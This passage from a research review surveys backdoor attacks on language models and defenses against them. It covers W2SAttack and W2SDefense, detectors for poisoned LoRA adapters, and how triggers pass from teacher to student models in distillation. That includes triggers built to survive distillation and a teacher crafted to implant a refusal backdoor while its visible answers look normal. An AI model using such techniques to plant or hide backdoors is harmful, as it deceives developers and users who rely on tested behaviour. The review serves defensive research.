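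The authors also say that W2SDefense gives the best result in every setting, but their own comparison on SST-2 includes an exception. On Qwen2.5, the attack success rate was 0.66% with PSIM and 7.04% with W2SDefense. PSIM, an earlier defense from some of the same researchers, filters out suspicious inputs and needs more computation than W2SDefense.

The ablation is interesting because it reverses the one for the attack. With the inserted sentence on SST-2, the ASR in percent was:

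| Terms in the loss | LLaMA3 | Vicuna | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 99.89 | 90.21 | 83.06 |
| Cross-entropy and distillation | 84.27 | 91.20 | 68.54 |
| Cross-entropy and alignment | 5.39 | 5.83 | 32.56 |
| All three | 9.13 | 10.89 | 10.89 |

Alignment had no effect in the attack without distillation, but it accounts for most of the defense's effect. Adding distillation makes the defense slightly worse on two of the three models. This may be because the defender's data contains no triggers. On clean reviews, the poisoned large model and the clean teacher already give similar answers, so distillation has little to correct. Their hidden states still differ everywhere, and changing the large model's to match the teacher's might also break the link between trigger and label. Zhao and colleagues don't test this explanation.

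W2SDefense needs clean training data, a teacher the defender can trust and access to the large model's weights. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* calls the clean teacher "often impractical" and offers RoRA, a modified form of LoRA that needs clean data but no teacher. The objection seems too strong when the teacher is BERT, which anyone can download from its official source and fine-tune with little computing power. A bigger difficulty is that the defender must be able to train the large model with LoRA. The victim in the W2SAttack scenario outsourced the training for lack of computing power, and a victim who could run W2SDefense could probably have trained the model themselves.

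Zhao and colleagues also did not try W2SDefense on a student poisoned by W2SAttack. In their tests of the defense, they planted backdoors by full fine-tuning, which changes all of the model's weights. W2SAttack puts the backdoor in the LoRA matrices, where it might be easier to remove. If those matrices arrive as a separate file, the victim can delete them, but this also removes the useful training.

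### Detecting a poisoned adapter

LoRA matrices often arrive as a separate file, called an adapter, and public repositories host many of them. In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to recognize backdoored adapters from their weights alone. The user doesn't need the trigger or the training data and doesn't have to run the language model. To build and test the classifier, they produced 13,300 adapters, some clean and some backdoored. For each adapter, the classifier takes the updates to two of the attention matrices in every layer, stacks them like the color channels of an image and passes them through a small convolutional network.

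When the training set included the attack being tested, PEFTGuard was right 98% to 100% of the time. It did much worse on unfamiliar attacks. A classifier trained only on rare-word backdoors scored 50% on each of three other kinds, no better than guessing. Training on three kinds at once, with some changes to the method, raised accuracy on the fourth to 90% to 95%.

It can also fail when the PEFT method changes. A classifier trained on LoRA adapters scored 50% on AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank during training, and gave every backdoored adapter a lower suspicion score than every clean one. A language model with different weight matrix dimensions needs a new classifier.

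Sun and colleagues did not include adapters made by W2SAttack in their tests. The attack uses familiar triggers and plain LoRA, which should make these adapters easier to detect. However, the teacher changes how training arrives at the weights, and the detector's poor transfer between attacks is a reason for caution. If the attacker delivers a complete model instead of an adapter and has changed nothing else, the victim can still recover the update by subtracting the original public weights.

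They also tried to remove a backdoor from an adapter-tuned model. Further fine-tuning on 5,000 clean reviews reduced the ASR from 100% to 9.8%. Fine-mixing, which blends the tuned weights with the original ones before fine-tuning, reduced it to 7.2% and kept accuracy at 96%. In the W2SDefense experiments, fine-tuning on clean data with LoRA often left the ASR above 90%. The setups differ in several ways, but these results fit the idea that a backdoor in an adapter is easier to remove than one in the base model.

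*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler detector, which reduces each adapter to 20 numbers that describe how concentrated its update is. The theory is that a backdoor is a simple rule, so its update should take up few directions. The detector classified all 100 test adapters correctly in each of three model families, but the test used the same two triggers as the training set, and each family needed 500 labeled adapters for calibration. Lelle found that a similar weight statistic separated clean from backdoored adapters perfectly on a 1.5-billion-parameter model but did little better than chance on a 7-billion-parameter one. Running the adapter on a range of candidate phrases and looking for odd reactions transferred better between models, but this method can miss a trigger unlike any phrase on the list.

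### Removal methods from 2026

Detection leads the victim to discard the model, but two papers from June 2026 propose a way to keep it without knowing the trigger. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), the defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and then trains the model to ignore that trigger, which also weakens the unknown backdoor. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) similarly reports that training a model to remove one backdoor can remove others. This approach would suit a victim of W2SAttack, who doesn't know the trigger, but it again requires training the large model.

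*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) trains the model to give the same answer, and form nearly the same internal representation, whether or not a text contains the trigger. The defender must therefore know the trigger or reconstruct it first. The paper also warns that some removal methods penalize the target label on triggered inputs, and the model may then send those inputs to a different wrong label. The ASR drops to near zero while the trigger still controls the answer. W2SDefense doesn't penalize the target label, so it is less prone to this problem, but its results on the four topics of AG's News include only ASR and clean accuracy. Accuracy on triggered news items would show whether the model again classifies them by their content.

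## What a compromised teacher means for weak-to-strong training

The term "weak-to-strong" is best known from research on supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. People may one day have to train models whose work they cannot fully check. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem with a small model standing in for the human. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those imperfect labels. The larger model often became more accurate than its supervisor, which is what they call weak-to-strong generalization. They measured it as

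performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

where the ceiling is the accuracy of the larger model after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 75% of the gap. The usual explanation is that the larger model already knows most of what it needs from its original training, so the labels only have to show it which task to perform.

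Zhao, Gan and colleagues cite this work as evidence that small models can guide large ones, and warn that the same arrangement could pass a backdoor to the large model.

Most distillation still uses a large model to train a smaller one. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) cites DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 as examples of model families whose developers used distillation to improve smaller models. Small models supervise large ones in narrower roles. W2SDefense (2025) uses a clean BERT to repair a larger model. Reward models, which score a model's answers during training, can also be smaller than the model they help to train. In 2022, OpenAI used one with 6 billion parameters to train the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT.

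### Labels, triggers and control of training

In weak-to-strong training the student receives only labels, whereas in W2SAttack it also receives the teacher's logits and final hidden states. With two classes, this difference is smaller when the labels are "soft", meaning that each is a probability p, because log(p ÷ (1 − p)) is exactly the difference between the teacher's two logits. A student trained on soft labels therefore receives most of the information in W2SAttack's distillation term. A hard label, "negative" or "positive", shows only which logit is larger.

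In W2SAttack, the student's training data contain the trigger. A developer doing weak-to-strong training starts from unlabeled inputs, which contain the trigger only if it occurs naturally or someone has planted it. Planting it may be easier here because the attacker would only have to add inputs. The poisoned teacher would then give them false labels, such as "negative" for a favorable review that contains the trigger. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, LoRA learned the backdoor better from false labels than from true ones.

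Who controls the training also matters. In W2SAttack, the attacker runs it and can choose the loss. In weak-to-strong training, the developer runs it, and an attacker can at most supply the teacher or contaminate the inputs. The developer can therefore inspect both the teacher and the inputs, unlike the victim in W2SAttack.

### A poisoned teacher with clean student data

The most relevant experiment for weak-to-strong training is a control test in the W2SAttack paper, in which Zhao and colleagues poisoned the teacher as usual but trained LLaMA-13B on clean data. The trigger was the rare word, and the table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

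| Student's data and teacher | SST-2 | CR | AG's News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data, no teacher | 30.36 | 16.84 | 27.56 |
| Poisoned data, poisoned teacher | 99.45 | 97.71 | 97.39 |
| Clean data, poisoned teacher | 2.42 | 1.87 | 2.21 |

The last row shows no sign of a backdoor. The student misclassifies about 4% of ordinary SST-2 reviews, so mistakes alone could produce an ASR of 2.42%. The teacher amplified a backdoor that was already in the student's data but could not transfer the backdoor by itself.

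One explanation is that the loss compares the two models only on the texts in the student's training set, and a poisoned teacher behaves much like a clean one when the trigger is absent. The trigger, a nonsense word, almost never occurs in real reviews, so the student was never trained on the teacher's output for it.

This is fairly strong evidence against the simplest worry, that a small teacher with a conventional rare-word backdoor will infect any large model it trains. The student had access to the teacher's logits and hidden states, which convey more than labels do, and still learned nothing about the trigger. However, Zhao and colleagues tried only one model and one kind of trigger. If the trigger were a sentence structure instead, it could occur in ordinary text, so clean data might accidentally expose the teacher's reaction to it.

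The test also doesn't show how much exposure is enough. With LoRA on SST-2, Zhao and colleagues used 1,000 poisoned examples, a seventh of the training set, for the rare-word and inserted-sentence triggers. On OPT, 300 examples for the sentence-structure trigger and 500 for the prompt trigger were enough for an ASR above 90%. Even 300 would be a lot to slip past a developer who checks the data, but these figures are weak evidence about other ways of training.

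*Weak-to-Strong Backdoor Attack for Large Language Models* does not test poisoned data with a clean teacher, so the table cannot show how much of the amplification depends on the teacher's backdoor. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025) covers a related case for image models. An attacker manipulated the training images at a poisoning rate of 10%, and a clean teacher then produced a strongly backdoored student. Using a trustworthy teacher is therefore not enough to keep a backdoor out of the student.

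### Transfer through clean data in later studies

Other groups have confirmed that ordinary backdoors rarely survive distillation on clean data. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) tested six existing backdoors that make a chat model comply with harmful requests. They distilled each poisoned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 teacher into a clean Llama 2 student of the same size, and all six students had an ASR below 6%. Five of the teachers had ASRs of only 10% to 37%, so there was little backdoor behavior to transfer. The sixth result is more convincing because the ASR fell from 93% in the teacher to 2% in the student.

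The result changes when the attacker plans for distillation. De Muri and colleagues designed triggers that overlap with ordinary text, so that the teacher's altered behavior partly shows on clean data. When they distilled an 8-billion-parameter Llama into a 3-billion-parameter one, the student's attack success rate reached about 60%.

Some of W2SAttack's results on harmful requests are hard to interpret because the students also became less safe without the trigger. A Qwen student complied with 63% of triggered requests and 45% of ordinary ones. A Mistral student complied with 21% of each, which is a general loss of safety rather than a backdoor. A second test, in which the trigger makes the model answer in French, gives clearer evidence. Three students answered in French 50% to 69% of the time with the trigger and at most 3.3% of the time without it. The 69% result came from a Llama 2 teacher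 and a Mistral student, so the two models don't need to share a starting point. This matters for weak-to-strong training because the teacher and student differ in size and often in origin.

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation*, had already found something similar for text classifiers, again from large to small. The ASR of ordinary triggers fell from 100% in the teacher to below 20% in the student, while triggers optimized to survive distillation kept an ASR of between 60% and almost 100%. But Cheng and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the user's dataset and type of model, and they note that their triggers work even when the teacher is clean. Some of the measured success must therefore come from words that mislead classifiers anyway. For image models, Yukun Chen and colleagues report in *Taught Well Learned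 Ill* (2025) that a backdoor dormant in the teacher can pass through clean data and become active in the student.

### Text or probabilities

How well a backdoor transfers can depend heavily on whether the student learns from the teacher's answers or its probabilities. Mansurov and colleagues trained teachers to refuse any request that contains a trigger, then distilled them into students of the same size or smaller. Some students learned from text the teacher had written, either answers to 3,000 ordinary questions or meaningless sequences of numbers. Others learned to match the teacher's probabilities on the same material. None of this material was meant to teach the backdoor. For the trigger that transferred best, the table gives the percentage of triggered requests that each student refused.

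| Student | Numbers, text | Numbers, probabilities | Answers, text | Answers, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| Gemma-4B | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 85.5 |
| Gemma-2B | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 56.5 |

Text alone passed on almost none of the backdoor, and the other three triggers showed the same pattern. A written answer shows only the word the teacher chose. The probabilities also show how close the teacher came to refusing, which can change slightly even when the full trigger is absent. Most of these figures come from one training run each, but the difference between text and probabilities is large and consistent enough that this matters little.

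A weak supervisor's general tendencies may be harder to keep out of a student than a backdoor that clean data never activate. Mansurov and colleagues also trained teachers on two sets of test questions, and students improved on those tests even though they learned only from number sequences. On ARC-Challenge, a student of a specially trained teacher beat a student of an ordinary teacher by almost nine points. The evidence from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, is weak because the difference was only 1.5 points, or about three questions.

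### Small amounts of exposure

Two papers from 2026 study on-policy distillation. In this method, the student writes its own answer, the teacher assigns a probability to each possible next word at every step, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. The student's answers are harmless at first and the teacher never supplies a harmful one, so the method might seem safe.

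Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found otherwise in *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, which tested language models with teachers at least as large as the student. They added the trigger to a small share of about 10,000 training prompts and supplied no harmful answers. With the trigger in 0.5% of prompts (around 50), the student's ASR was 32% to 72%. At 2%, it reached 89% for one pair of models, compared with 53% to 62% for three conventional forms of distillation. One of those three used only the teacher's written answers and reached 57%. This doesn't contradict Mansurov and colleagues, whose training questions were clean. A teacher's written answers convey little about a backdoor unless the prompts contain the trigger, which causes the teacher to write harmful answers.

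To find out what carried the backdoor, Fu and colleagues removed the trigger's effect on the teacher's probabilities. The student then behaved almost the same with and without the trigger. This is direct evidence, though from a different setting, for the earlier suggestion that W2SAttack works only if the trigger shifts the teacher's scores on the student's training texts.

The second paper, *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026), is by an overlapping group and concerns models that answer questions about images. The teachers were again at least as large as the students, and the backdoor made the model refuse when an image contained the trigger. The ASR stayed at zero until triggered images made up 2.5% to 12.5% of the data, depending on the models, and soon afterwards reached 85% to almost 100%.

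A short derivation accounts for this jump. Let p be the student's probability of refusing, z = log(p ÷ (1 − p)) the same quantity as a logit, and h the refusal tendency toward which the teacher pulls the student. Each training step changes z in proportion to

p(1 − p)(h − z)

The factor p(1 − p) is about 0.001 when p is 0.001 and 0.25 when p is 0.5, or about 250 times as large. The student therefore learns very slowly while refusals are rare and much faster once they become likely. The derivation is only a rough guide because it assumes small steps and holds some of the probabilities fixed.

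It also implies that the threshold depends on how long training lasts, and the experiments support this. In one run with 10% triggered images, the ASR was zero after 350 steps, 74% after 400 and 98% after 800. When the researchers reused answers the student had written before training, the ASR was 0.4% after 400 steps and 98.9% after 800. Contamination that seems harmless in a short run may therefore implant the backdoor in a longer one.

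The same paper describes a teacher that could pass on its backdoor without any triggered images in the student's data. The teacher was trained to keep answering normally when the trigger was present but to give refusals a higher probability than usual, so testing its answers would not have revealed the problem. The student refused 73% of triggered images and 5% of ordinary ones.

None of these studies uses a teacher smaller than its student. They show that Zhao and colleagues' result with clean data does not hold for every backdoor, but not that a small teacher could pass a backdoor to a much larger model through clean data. A large student might pick up faint patterns more easily, or its existing knowledge might outweigh them. An experiment with a small teacher, a distillation-aware trigger and clean data would help settle this.

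### When a strong student copies its teacher's errors

Weak-to-strong generalization depends on the student not copying all of its teacher's mistakes. This is easiest when the mistakes follow no pattern the student can learn. A backdoor creates a learnable pattern, because the teacher makes the same mistake whenever the trigger appears.

Suppose a poisoned teacher labels 10,000 reviews, half of them favorable, and 200 contain the trigger. The trigger causes the teacher to mislabel about 100 favorable reviews as negative. The teacher might also make 1,000 scattered mistakes. To reproduce those, the student would have to memorize many separate cases, but it could reproduce all 100 trigger errors by learning the simple rule that any review with the trigger is negative. A student could therefore avoid most of its teacher's errors and score very well on ordinary reviews, yet still learn the backdoor.

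If none of the 10,000 reviews contains the trigger, these 100 false labels don't exist, and the student has no such rule to learn. Zhao and colleagues tested this case as a control.

Burns and colleagues got some of their best results by adding a loss term that rewards the student for keeping its own confident answers when they conflict with the supervisor's. With this term, a GPT-4 student trained by a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2 performed close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The term might also protect against a backdoor, since a strong model can often recognize that a triggered review is favorable. But it could strengthen the backdoor once the student has learned the trigger and become confident in the wrong answer. The backdoor studies discussed here do not test the term.

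### Checks on the teacher, the data and the student

A developer who uses one model to train another should know where both the teacher and the training inputs came from, because the data may be poisoned or the teacher may be built to pass on a backdoor through clean text. Unlabeled prompts need checking too, because the teacher can supply the harmful signal. If the teacher comes from an untrusted source and the prompts are clean, training on its written answers or hard labels instead of its probabilities should reduce the risk, but the student may be less capable.

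Filtering the student's harmful answers during training offers little protection in on-policy distillation. In the image study, the ASR stayed between 78% and almost 100% after the researchers removed every refusal from the training answers. In the text study, Fu and colleagues propose comparing the teacher's probabilities for a prompt and for a reworded version without its unusual words. If the two differ by more than a set amount, the student learns from the reworded version's probabilities. This lowered the ASR from 89% to 15%, while ONION, the filter for out-of-place words, lowered it to 31%. But ONION left more harmful answers to ordinary prompts, and both defenses left a similar gap of 9 to 10 points between triggered and ordinary prompts. The new defense also assumes that triggers are uncommon words.

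The student needs its own tests, because a backdoored teacher can produce a clean student, and a teacher that answers normally can produce a backdoored one. The tests should cover the final model, since a backdoor can appear after a check halfway through training. They should also look for a kind of behavior, such as refusal, rather than exact wording. Mansurov and colleagues found the teacher's refusal sentence in none of the students' answers, even though one student refused 85.5% of triggered requests in its own words. Even careful tests can miss a backdoor if they don't include the trigger, so it is very important to know where the teacher and the data came from.
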